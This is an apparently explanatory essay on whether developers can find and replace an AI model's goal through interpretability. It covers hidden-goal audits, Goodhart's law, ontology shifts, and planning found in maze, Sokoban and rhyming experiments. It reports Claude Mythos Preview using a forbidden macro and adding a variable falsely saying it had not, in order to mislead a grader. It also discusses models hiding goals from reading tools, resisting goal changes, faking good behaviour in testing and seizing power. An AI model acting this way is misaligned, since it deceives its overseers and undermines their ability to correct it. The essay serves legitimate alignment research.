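These audits show that current tools can sometimes reveal a goal that a model conceals, but a goal that nobody planted would probably be harder to find. The invented documents described the biases explicitly and gave them a name, so the model had learned words for what it was hiding. A goal that develops gradually during training might have no name, and the verbalizer might not be able to express it. The researchers also knew to read the activations just before the middle of the model, because an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they read a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but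 not the idea behind them. Someone auditing a new model would not know in advance which layer to read.

The agent also knew that the model was misaligned, and the graders knew the correct answer. In a real audit, investigators have to decide when to stop looking. If they find one odd habit and a plausible reason for it, they can't check whether a more important goal remains undiscovered.

The tools have also found things that nobody planted. In tests before its release, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added a variable to its code indicating that it hadn't. The descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to mislead a grader. This shows that the method can work outside invented cases, but the false statement was already visible in the code. The descriptions helped explain one act of cheating, but this doesn't show that the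 method can find a lasting goal that has left no sign in the output.

### Ruling out everything else

To retarget a model, a developer needs to find the intended concept and show that no other goal still influences the model's decisions. A single successful experiment can show that a concept affects behaviour, but ruling out other goals requires accounting for everything in the model that could influence the decision.

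The results of planted-goal audits are useful only if we can use them to estimate how often an audit finds unplanted goals. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and an audit finds 80% of these goals with no false alarms. A model that passes then has a 2% chance of having one (0.02/0.92). If the audit finds 80% of planted goals but only 20% of unplanted ones, a model that passes still has an 8% chance of having an unplanted goal (0.08/0.98), close to the original 10%. Nobody has measured the rate for unplanted goals, because that would require a set of models whose unplanted goals researchers already knew.

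Disabling a concept is also an inconclusive test. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the concept may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may be able to do the same job. The XOR network had 85 circuits that could each do the task alone, so its behaviour could easily stay the same without one of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for every state of the network and give causal reasons for leaving anything out.

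Current reading tools fall well short of this. Natural language autoencoders leave 20–40% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that percentage is a poor guide to how much important information they miss. A signal that determines whether an AI reports its own mistakes might account for only 0.1% of the variation, so even a tool that explained 99.9% could miss it.

Compute also limits how much of a transcript investigators can examine. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation vector, and its developers consider it impractical to apply it to every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Investigators therefore have to choose which positions to examine, and they may miss those where a hidden goal is active.

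Training a model against a reading tool can make the tool less reliable, because the model may learn to represent the same information in a way the tool misses.

Developers may therefore be able to confirm some narrow claims, such as that the user's intention is decodable from a particular direction, that the model uses this direction, and that the direction matches the intended concept in the cases they tested. They could be much more confident if several methods based on different assumptions agreed. When Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculator, for example, its descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer. An independent method that traces the influence of individual features supported this explanation. Two methods can still miss the same thing, so their agreement is better evidence that what they found is real than that they found everything relevant in the model.

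### Concepts placed by design

Developers could avoid some of this searching by deciding during training where to place a concept. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* tested this in a small experiment with colours. A network encoded a colour's red, green and blue values as four numbers, then rebuilt the colour from them. An extra training penalty pulled examples labelled "red" towards a fixed point in the four-dimensional space. Other penalties spread the colours out and kept vivid ones close to a plane.

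The labels were deliberately unreliable, and even pure red received its label only half the time. Red still ended up in the intended place, and the other vivid colours formed a colour wheel around it. But colours already have a simple geometric structure, and the network had only a few hundred parameters. According to the post, the method may not work for large language models, and labelling examples of an abstract concept such as deception would be much harder.

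The company Guide Labs claims to have built concepts into a full language model. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer between the main network and the step that chooses words. The company collected tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained a labelling system that marked where these concepts occur in over a trillion tokens of text.

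The concept layer splits the final activations into three parts, for labelled concepts, for unlabelled concepts that the model discovers itself, and for a residual that captures whatever is left. The score for each possible next word is a sum of their contributions. In simplified form, it is

score(y) = Σₖ aₖ(eₖ · W_y) + u · W_y + r · W_y

Here aₖ is the strength of labelled concept k, eₖ is its direction, W_y holds the output weights for the word y, and u and r are the unlabelled and residual parts. If the labelled concepts contribute 3 to a word's score, the unlabelled ones 1.5 and the residual 0.5, the total is 5. These parts account for the whole score, whereas a sparse autoencoder always leaves some reconstruction error. A developer can strengthen or weaken a concept by changing its aₖ.

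According to the company, the concept layer makes up only 4% of the model's parameters, and the loss in performance doesn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. The company also reports that larger versions predict the labelled concepts more accurately and rely less on the residual. These claims all come from the company and are based largely on interpretability measures it defined itself.

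Even if the labels are correct, the sum shows only which concepts raised a word's score, not how the main network determined their strengths. Any planning would probably happen in the main network, before the concept layer. The labels also describe what a passage is about, so a concept labelled "user intent" might not represent what the current user wants.

Wentworth's objection applies strongly here, because the company chose most of the vocabulary before training the model. He argues that early attempts to program concepts into AI by hand failed because researchers chose categories without discovering which ones suited the problem. Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts partly answer this objection, since they can capture what the chosen vocabulary leaves out. But developers have to interpret those concepts with the same kinds of tools they would use on any other model.

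Choosing where a model represents a concept also doesn't determine what the concept means. As with the reporter in the diamond vault, if the labels miss the most skilful deception, the model may learn to represent "deception that people notice" at the chosen point. It could still represent undetected deception elsewhere, and a developer who watched only the chosen point wouldn't see it.

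## Whether a concept stays right under optimization and further learning

A concept can pass every test developers devise and still make a bad goal. An occasional error in the concept does little harm while a model uses it only for prediction. Once the concept is the goal, the model searches for plans that score highly on it, so an error that raises a plan's score makes the model more likely to choose that plan. The model may also keep learning, which can change what the concept covers.

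### What optimization does to a small error

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that describes something well tends to fail once someone optimizes for it. A short calculation supports Wentworth's view that an approximate match is still good enough if it is robust.

Let U(x) be how good a plan x is according to the intended target, and V(x) the score that the chosen concept gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. The AI picks x′, the plan with the highest V, and x* is the plan with the highest U. Then

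U(x′) ≥ V(x′) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the difference, and the middle step holds because no plan has a higher V than x′. The AI therefore loses at most 2ε, however many plans it compares. If plans score between 0 and 100 and ε is 1, the plan it chooses scores within 2 points of the best one. Wentworth states this bound in the 2023 version of *The Plan* and explains the reasoning in the discussion under an earlier post, *Why Agent Foundations*.

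The bound fails if V is badly wrong in even one region. Wentworth's example is a Soviet nail factory that central planners judge by the number of nails it makes. Suppose the factory gets 1,000 kilograms of steel a day, and nails under 5 grams are useless. As long as every nail weighs at least 5 grams, the number of nails equals the number of useful nails, so the measure has no error. The most useful nails the factory can make in a day is 200,000, at 5 grams each. But it could instead make a million 1-gram tacks, which would score five times as high and all be useless. An inspector who compared the measure with years of ordinary production would have found nothing wrong with it. When the planners switched to judging by weight, the factory made big, useless chunks of metal.

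A more powerful search is more likely to reach such a region, so a concept that is safe in a weak planner could be dangerous in a strong one. Suppose a concept is wrong about only one plan in a million, but gives such plans the highest scores. The 460 random tests that can rule out a 1% error rate would include a faulty plan only about 0.05% of the time. An AI that considers a thousand random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an AI that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it.

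Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, similarly distinguish goals whose error is small everywhere, which are not very vulnerable to optimization, from goals that leave a couple of dimensions unspecified, which probably are. A concept learned from ordinary life could easily have such gaps, because many things that a powerful AI could change hardly vary there.

### What a robust definition would look like

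Wentworth's example of a device that leaks secrets by radio shows what it takes to close such gaps. Suppose the secret signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is R = X². X and R have zero correlation because the cases where X is 1 and −1 cancel out, but anyone who receives R knows whether X is 0. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits in X.

If the mutual information is zero, then for any calculation g that an attacker performs on R,

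I(X; g(R)) ≤ I(X; R) = 0

A robust definition of an alignment target would have to hold just as generally. For example, a definition of "the developers can still correct this AI" would have to give a low score to every plan that removes their control, even an unfamiliar one. Nobody has such a definition. Harms's formula for corrigibility looked promising but could reward the opposite of what Harms intended.

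A reader of *Why Agent Foundations* objected that engineers can never confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. If two unrelated fair coins are each flipped three times and both land heads, heads, tails, the estimated mutual information is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. Wentworth replied that engineers can still design devices that leak almost no information, just as programmers can avoid infinite loops even though no general method detects them all. The reader answered that programmers can inspect their programs, whereas engineers see only a limited sample of how a physical device behaves. Another participant pointed out that engineers know a lot about how their hardware works, and that a thick enough lead wall reduces the leak to a tolerable level.

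The most useful reply distinguished two ways the device could fail. An attacker might analyse the radio signal in an unexpected way, or the engineers might have overlooked a different signal, such as the device's vibrations. Zero mutual information between the secret and the radio signal prevents only the first failure. Similarly, even a perfect definition of control would not protect developers if the AI's world model omitted one of the ways its plan removes their control.

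Wentworth also suggested that researchers might recognize a robust definition by its reliable relationships with other defined concepts. We trust the modern definition of force, for example, largely because force relates reliably to mass and acceleration, each of which has its own definition. He expects that defining human values will likewise require robust definitions of goals, world models and abstraction.

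### Concepts that include the raters' mistakes

Developers who use human ratings to select a target can predict one region where it will stop matching what they intend, namely the cases that raters misjudge. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses Yudkowsky's claim that raters' mistakes follow simple, predictable patterns. He argued that an AI that perfectly learned and maximized what human raters reward would kill the raters.

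Random mistakes in the ratings do less damage than systematic ones because no concept can predict them. Systematic mistakes favour a concept that predicts them over the intended one. Suppose raters judge 95% of answers correctly but accept the other 5%, which are wrong, because of their confident tone. The concept "correct answer" then matches 95% of the ratings, while "answer that raters reward" matches all of them.

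The second concept, which includes the raters' preferences, may take longer to describe. But a learner that instead treats the mistakes as random needs an average of 0.29 bits per rating to record which ratings are mistakes. If the second concept takes 20 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter description overall after about 70 ratings. Neural networks don't count bits like this, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a modest amount of data could be enough to favour the wrong concept.

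Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes a more hopeful possibility. A model that has already learned a concept of human values from prediction might adopt that concept as its goal, because the concept fits the ratings fairly well and is simpler than a detailed account of how people produced them. Wentworth gave AI about a 10% chance of being aligned by default.

Steve Byrnes, whose plan was to strengthen an AI's concept of human flourishing, doubts that the intended concept is simpler than the unintended one. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what people believe. He expects an AI to learn the second rule first because it is more closely connected to how people react. If so, stopping training early would not help.

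Developers who choose a concept by inspection can test it for known biases, for instance by using confident answers they know are wrong. They can't test for mistakes they share with the raters and haven't noticed.

### When the model's picture of the world changes

Even a concept that matches the intended one in every case today may lose its meaning in an ontology shift, when the AI replaces the concepts it uses to describe the world. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer determines how to evaluate a situation.

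Alignment researchers often discuss the same problem using an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, and its model of physics treats atoms as basic objects. The AI then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new ontology has no basic carbon atom, but it includes nuclei with six protons and six, seven or eight neutrons. People would call all of these carbon, but the original definition doesn't settle whether they count. If the AI decides that none of them do, it may give every plan a score of zero. Or it might devote all its efforts to the tiny chance that the old physics is right, because only then could it make any diamond.

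An agent whose goal refers only to its own sensory input avoids such crises, since the input stays the same whichever theory the agent adopts. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about the world, and an agent could manipulate its input without improving anything.

He proposes translating the goal instead. If U gives the value of each state in the old ontology and φ maps states of the new ontology to states of the old one, the new goal gives each new state x the value U(φ(x)). With a good map, the agent can translate a state from either ontology to the other, predict the result of an action there, translate that result back, and get nearly the same answer as if it had never translated. A program searches for the φ and the reverse map that come closest to this.

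De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and then learns that there are five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the new corridor's middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The right end kept its value of 1, and every other position had a value of 0.

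The agent can recognize the right end by sight, so this goal is easy to translate. If the goal had been to stand in the third position from the left, the same map would give a value of 1 to the fourth position in the new corridor and about 0.5 to the third. That is correct if the programmers wanted the agent to stand next to the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. We can't tell which they meant by comparing the two ontologies. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

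### Three remedies

One remedy is to choose a concept that further learning will not change. Natural latents are appealing partly for this reason, since different learners should be able to recover them. The concept of temperature survived the move from classical to quantum physics because a thermometer gives the same reading under both theories. De Blanc's agent has a problem because its programmers instead defined temperature by the movement of atoms.

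Byrnes knows of no concept that would be enough for this remedy. The concept would have to stay precise in every future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other dangerous AIs. He also points out that the AI's actions can change which concepts are natural. For example, to judge a new technology, the AI has to judge the world that would exist after people adopted it, and that world may have different natural abstractions from ours.

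Stuart Armstrong's approach, concept extrapolation, assumes that concepts will have to change and aims to change them in the way people would want. When a concept stops covering new cases, the AI would work out several ways of extending it that fit the old examples, then act cautiously or ask people which they prefer. The diamond maximizer might ask whether "carbon" means every nucleus with six protons or only those that also have six neutrons. This works if one of the extensions is right and people understand the question. Both are true in the carbon example, but people may have no opinion about a situation they can't imagine.

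The remaining remedy is to find the concept again after each round of learning and reconnect the planner to it. Wentworth expected to repeat retargeting during training. Errors can accumulate if developers compare each new version only with the previous one. If each version is within ε of the last, the fiftieth could differ from the original by 50ε, and the limit on the loss grows from 2ε to 100ε. Comparing every version with fresh human judgements prevents this build-up but requires verifying the concept again each time.

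An AI might also resist having its goal changed, as Soares and his co-authors warned. Byrnes thinks this is a strong default for an AI that cares about the distant future, but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older.

Developers could avoid repeated checks by stopping the AI from learning, but Gillen and Barnett argue that this would make it much less useful. An AI that does original science has to learn things that nobody specified in advance. For example, the discovery that some squid have very large nerve fibres allowed Hodgkin and Huxley to insert electrodes and find out how nerve signals work. Gillen and Barnett think the AI would also have to direct its own learning, because having people direct it would be much slower and would work well only if they understood both the problem and what the AI lacked.

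### Goals that come loose

*Misalignment and Catastrophe* gives several reasons why an AI's apparent goal might change as it becomes more capable. They concern behavioural training, such as training by reward, and each involves something that looks like the intended goal during training:

- **A false belief.** Developers penalize an AI for cheating on puzzles. Instead of learning to value honest solutions, it comes to believe that cheating doesn't work. When it discovers its mistake, it starts to cheat.
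- **A separate constraint.** An AI learns the goal "make money" together with a mechanism that blocks actions resembling theft. Later it pays someone else to steal, because the mechanism doesn't recognize this.
- **A goal set by observation.** An AI takes its goal from a puzzle's description. During a longer task, it comes across text that looks like a puzzle description and adopts a new goal by accident.

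These arguments don't apply directly to a goal that developers write in the model's own concepts, because they no longer have to install the goal through feedback on behaviour. The critic who told Herd that this approach would need extremely good interpretability still considered it much better than behavioural training, but thought three other problems would remain: the goal would have to withstand optimization, the ontology could change, and some part of the AI might pursue a different goal.

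A retargeted model could also keep the false beliefs and separate constraints it acquired in earlier training. If it behaves well under its new goal only because it believes that cheating never works, developers may credit the goal for behaviour that depends on the belief.

### Correcting desires too little or too much

In 2025, Byrnes described a dilemma for any attempt to give an AI lasting desires. He imagined an AI with two learning processes. One updates its beliefs, for example when it learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires according to a reward, so that it wants to repeat whatever turned out well.

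If the second process continues indefinitely, the AI's desires match the reward more and more closely, including its flaws. An AI whose reward depends on human approval might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. If developers install a desire and then stop or limit this process, they avoid that outcome but face the problem of concept extrapolation. The AI has to keep updating its beliefs to be useful, and those updates can change what the concept behind the desire covers. Byrnes thinks both Wentworth's retargeting and his own plan face this problem, and he has become more pessimistic about his plan since proposing it in 2023.

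Byrnes is concerned that the associations that make up a concept can conflict. Suppose an AI wants to be helpful and could persuade an unhappy religious fundamentalist to abandon their faith. This might fit some of its associations with helpfulness, such as making people happier, but go against others, such as respecting their wishes. A person would reflect on the case and consult their own moral feelings. Byrnes doesn't know what an AI without such feelings would do.

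He thinks people underestimate this problem because words like "flourishing" partly mean "good". When we ask whether a strange future counts as human flourishing, we consult our own sense of what is good, so the concept always seems to extend correctly. An AI that has learned only the associations doesn't have that sense to guide it.

Several readers replied that language models already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes agreed that the models of the time were basically fine, and said this was because they were trained on human writing, which contains plenty of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He expects future AI to rely less on imitating people and to face situations as new to it as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. One reader answered that people don't have a reliable method for such cases either.

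Byrnes thinks human compassion shows that desires can be updated selectively, though he offers no complete solution. In his account, our brains learn to recognize other people's feelings only while those people are physically present. This could help explain why most of us don't gradually learn to betray absent friends whenever it benefits us.

### How exact the match must be

All these problems are most serious for an AI that pursues its goal as far as possible. Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote about this, thinks developers can avoid building such an AI. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs will have strange, inhuman motives and that this will lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that the motives may be strange and that optimizing the future for slightly wrong values could leave it almost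 worthless. But he wants AIs that follow instructions and reject actions such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power, and he argues that this doesn't require their concepts to match ours exactly.

Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI may still be honest in every dangerous situation it meets, just as two honest people may disagree only about far-fetched cases. It uses its concept to reject dishonest actions, not to find the most schmonest action possible. Carlsmith compares rejecting dishonest actions to recognizing cats in new photographs, which an image classifier can do even if its concept of a cat differs from ours. Designing the most catlike image possible would probably require a concept closer to ours.

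But an AI can put pressure on a constraint without maximizing it. If it also has an ambitious goal, it will look for the best plan the constraint allows. Suppose certain plans for seizing power would serve the goal better than any acceptable plan, and the constraint has a 99.9% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. The chance that it blocks all of them is 99% if there are ten such plans, but only about 1 in 22,000 if there are 10,000. Real errors would not be independent, but the calculation shows why Carlsmith wants developers to restrict an AI's opportunities as well as its motives. He recognizes that an AI might find a way around its constraints, give them too little weight, or change its ontology so that they no longer apply as intended.

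Yudkowsky and Soares therefore disagree with Carlsmith partly about how many opportunities the AI will have. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many motives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and that this will give it a reason to take over. Carlsmith replies that other motives could outweigh this one if taking over is difficult and risky. His argument is much weaker if taking over is easy and the AI can do it in many ways.

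They also disagree about how much future situations will differ from training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to face radically new situations constantly, because its intelligence gives it more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to make an AI more capable while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at that level before giving it any. The AI would then have less change to cope with, but this might not help if it behaved well during testing just to be given more freedom later.

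People also disagree about what happens when the match is imperfect. Carlsmith points out that there is an argument that slightly wrong values would probably lead to catastrophe, but nobody has given a comparable argument about a slightly wrong concept of corrigibility. His own evidence that such a concept wouldn't lead to catastrophe is limited. Image classifiers often cope with new photographs, but people can also design images that fool them. An AI that searches for plans its constraints fail to block is more like someone designing such an image than someone taking an ordinary photograph.

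Whether the concept found by Wentworth's procedure stays right enough under optimization depends on how developers use it. If they make it the goal of a powerful search, it must be approximately right for every plan the search could reach. If they use it to reject unacceptable plans for a limited task, they can tolerate more errors, provided that few harmful plans are available and the AI gains little by choosing them. Carlsmith makes his case mainly for AIs of intermediate ability. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain an AI smarter than people, and hopes that earlier AIs can help find a better method.

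## Whether a model has a goal that can be replaced

A concept that means the right thing is useful as a goal only if developers can make the model pursue it. Wentworth's procedure does this by changing the goal of the model's internal search. This works only if the search can serve many different goals and some place in the model sets the search's goal. A mind could meet only the first condition. People, for example, can plan for almost any goal, but nobody knows of a place in the brain where a surgeon could write a new one.

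### General-purpose search

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves or solves it. Such a process is retargetable because giving it a different goal produces a different plan. His example is a man who helps run LessWrong and whose jobs over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas, and moderating online debates.

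Wentworth thinks people mostly plan by settling one choice at a time. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries, for example, finds a free hour first, then picks a shop near wherever they will be. Many readers of the original proposal, however, took "search" to mean generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which quickly becomes impractical. If a plan involves ten choices with ten options each, there are 10 billion complete plans, but a planner that can settle the choices one at a time has to consider only 100 options.

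A search can also call itself on subproblems. For example, a route planner going from Los Angeles to Seattle might first search for a route to Sacramento. Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions, and that a single procedure that handles every subproblem is more compact than a separate procedure for each. Ruthenis adds that agents often face situations for which they could not have memorized a response, which rewards general problem-solving directly.

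Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, disputed the argument from compactness because common training methods favour small weights, which is not obviously the same as favouring a short description. He also thought that being able to reuse search on subproblems would favour search only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, and not in transformers, the design behind most language models. The post still made him think search was substantially more likely. His point about transformers is weaker for models that reason at length in writing, since they apply the same weights again to text they have already produced.

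It is also unclear what would count as finding a search. *Searching for Search* notes that there seem to be many more kinds of search algorithm than the usual examples suggest. A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that his definition might cover the standard formula for fitting a line to data. The formula solves a whole class of problems without comparing alternatives, so a researcher looking for a list of candidate plans wouldn't find one.

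### Shortcuts that serve one goal

Much of the 2022 discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* concerned heuristics, the rules of thumb that tell a search where to look first. The pathfinding algorithm A* shows what they do. For each place n that it could explore next, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the distance travelled to reach n, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the distance still to go. A* first explores the place with the lowest g(n) + h(n). Shah objected that developers who changed the goal would also have to change h. With the old h, the search would keep exploring toward the old goal. He also expected the heuristics of a powerful AI to be extremely specialized.

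Shah also pointed out that a model capable of 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then what it does depends mostly on which plans it generates. Suppose a company's AI generates ten plans for raising profits and picks the best. If developers change only the last step, so that the AI picks the plan customers would like most, it still chooses from ten plans for raising profits.

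Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own heuristics by relaxation, which means ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the answer as a guide. For example, if we ignore the walls of a maze, we can estimate the distance to the exit as the straight-line distance. From (0, 0), the estimate is 5 if the exit is at (3, 4) and 13 if it is at (5, 12), so changing the destination updates the heuristic automatically. He also argued that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it helps a busy person to start with their calendar whether they are planning a holiday or a workout.

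Another commenter answered with the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines a search with heuristics that are useful only for winning. If its goal were changed to one about how many pawns it has, its judgements about which moves are likely to win would no longer help. Its tables of solved endgames would also be useless, and it would need new ones. The commenter expected specialized heuristics to multiply a search's speed, and compared the speedup to that of a good sorting algorithm over random sorting. Sorting ten cards by shuffling them until they are in order takes 3.6 million shuffles on average, while an ordinary method takes a few dozen comparisons.

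A third participant accepted that a retargeted AI might be inefficient but thought it would be good enough, because developers with such tools could probably retarget every AI that mattered. The commenter replied that efficiency matters even under moderate competition.

Mazes and chess are extreme cases. A model that handles requests from millions of users has to plan for many goals, so its heuristics are probably less specialized than Stockfish's. But few of those requests resemble "do what is best for people in the long run". As the Stockfish commenter pointed out, an AI that has a concept of human values may still be bad at estimating how an action will affect them years later. If so, developers who replaced its goal would get an AI that has the right goal but is bad at choosing actions that achieve it.

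### The outermost goal

Shah and Wentworth eventually found that they had been imagining different systems. Shah was imagining an AI that is entirely a search for one fixed goal. Training would put no pressure on such a search to stay general, and could fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth was imagining an AI that contains a search procedure and calls it with whatever subgoal the AI is working on.

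Shah then asked what would happen to the part of the AI that chooses those subgoals. If developers could replace it with a fixed concept without crippling the AI, he asked, why had training not already put "reward" there? In response, Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost call, leaving the AI free to set subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained model could be built like this, and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a model. He still expected search to play a minor part in real systems, and it wasn't clear to him where the model's concepts would be.

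The reply identifies which goal to change but doesn't establish that the model has an outermost goal. A model might choose its subgoals by habit, by imitating what a person would do next, or by responding to whatever is in its context. Wentworth himself thinks most people usually rely on stored responses and rarely use their general search. Shah expected that a person couldn't be retargeted. Wentworth expected that it would be possible with good enough tools, but that the resulting person would pursue the target single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human.

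Developers could benefit from finding the outermost goal even if they couldn't rewrite it. One commenter suggested that they could read the goal early in training and restart training with different settings if the goal was wrong.

### Values spread through a mind

The disagreement resumed in the comments on the 2025 update of Wentworth's plan. One commenter called retargeting a search to human values nonsensical, arguing that a mind's values are spread messily across it. On this view, giving a mind precise new values is about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch.

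The commenter asked readers to imagine editing a person so that they would prove the Riemann hypothesis, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life. Making number theory more appealing might lead them to study it for years, but they wouldn't do the rest. Implanting the memory of a solemn promise would work only if the promise outweighed everything else they care about for the rest of their life.

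The same commenter thought it might become possible, after perhaps a century of research, to make someone work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, as people already do when a problem interests them. Afterwards, the person's habits, principles and relationships would take over again. The commenter objected that defenders of retargeting infer from this short-term flexibility that a mind has a slot for its ultimate goal.

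Another participant replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't hold. When asked what we would do if we had completely different goals, we give answers that are not much worse than the plans we make for ourselves. Planning ability therefore seems to be separate from goals, at least over short periods. An edit that started this kind of hypothetical planning in a model and never let it stop would redirect a great deal of the model's ability.

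The commenter then considered a person who has been edited to work on a hard problem in algebraic number theory, alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies. To make progress, the person has to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing. But someone who can ask that will also ask why they are working on this problem at all, and it is hard to remove the second question without damaging their ability to ask the first. False memories of a promised reward might keep them working, but anyone who could make the reward convincing could usually just offer it. After several hours of thought, the commenter became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, provided a tenth of the person's full effort would be enough.

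Short-term flexibility is weak evidence about lasting goals because small chances of reverting accumulate. Suppose an edited goal has a 1% chance each day of reverting to earlier values. It will almost certainly last ten minutes but has only a 2.6% chance of lasting a year. An advantage with an AI is that developers can reapply an edit at every step of its computation, which the commenter thought more promising than a single edit. But the edit would have to keep working as the AI learned and developed, possibly far beyond the state in which developers tested the edit.

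### Redirecting a maze solver

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Three measures of distance correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network therefore seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

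The researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, the active area followed the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork between the two goals 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

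The researchers then set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this by the average probability of each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square. In small mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, a network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, though it could still arrive by a detour. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner were the hardest targets.

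This is the most literal example of retargeting, but the edit changed where the network went for cheese and left cheese as its goal. The network also still tended to head for the corner. An equivalent edit to an AI that serves its user might change which person it treats as the user without changing its concept of service or any competing goals.

### Learned plans in Sokoban

The maze experiment didn't show that the network planned ahead. Later studies looked for planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agents were model-free, meaning they learned from rewards without a built-in simulator of the game.

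Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, and their predictions together formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent extended these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent by altering the plans inside the network.

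In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a similar agent stores its plan in individual channels. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. When they erased what the 59 planning channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. They also identified weights that extend a path one square at a time. Activations are negative at obstacles, and the same weights carry these negative values back along the path, removing its last few steps and letting another route emerge.

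This is strong evidence that training can produce a search nobody designed. The search is also somewhat general. The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4.

There is much less evidence that the agent's goal can be replaced. The network starts its paths at boxes and targets because its weights respond to those objects. Someone might be able to fake a target, as Mini and colleagues faked the cheese, but giving the agent a different kind of goal, such as lining the boxes up along a wall, would probably require changing the weights that start the paths. The results also show that an edit can reliably control the agent's actions without controlling its goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen, they succeeded 88.1%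 of the time by editing the channels for box and agent movements, and 99.7% of the time by editing channels that hold only the next move and so contain less information about where the agent is going.

### Plans in language models

Language models also plan, at least over short distances. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that candidate rhymes were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they added "green", the model wrote a line leading up to "green". The later experiment that changed a planned rabbit into a mouse gave a similar result.

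When researchers replaced the end point of a plan in these experiments, the model built a new route to it, as Wentworth's search is supposed to do. But the plan covered a single line and the prompt supplied the goal of rhyming, so the edit changed only a subgoal.

People retarget language models every day by giving them instructions. This is good evidence that the models can work towards many goals, but instructions leave in place whatever disposition makes a model follow some of them and refuse others. A developer who wants to replace the model's outermost goal has to change that disposition, and the rhyming experiments don't show where it is.

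### Giving a concept value

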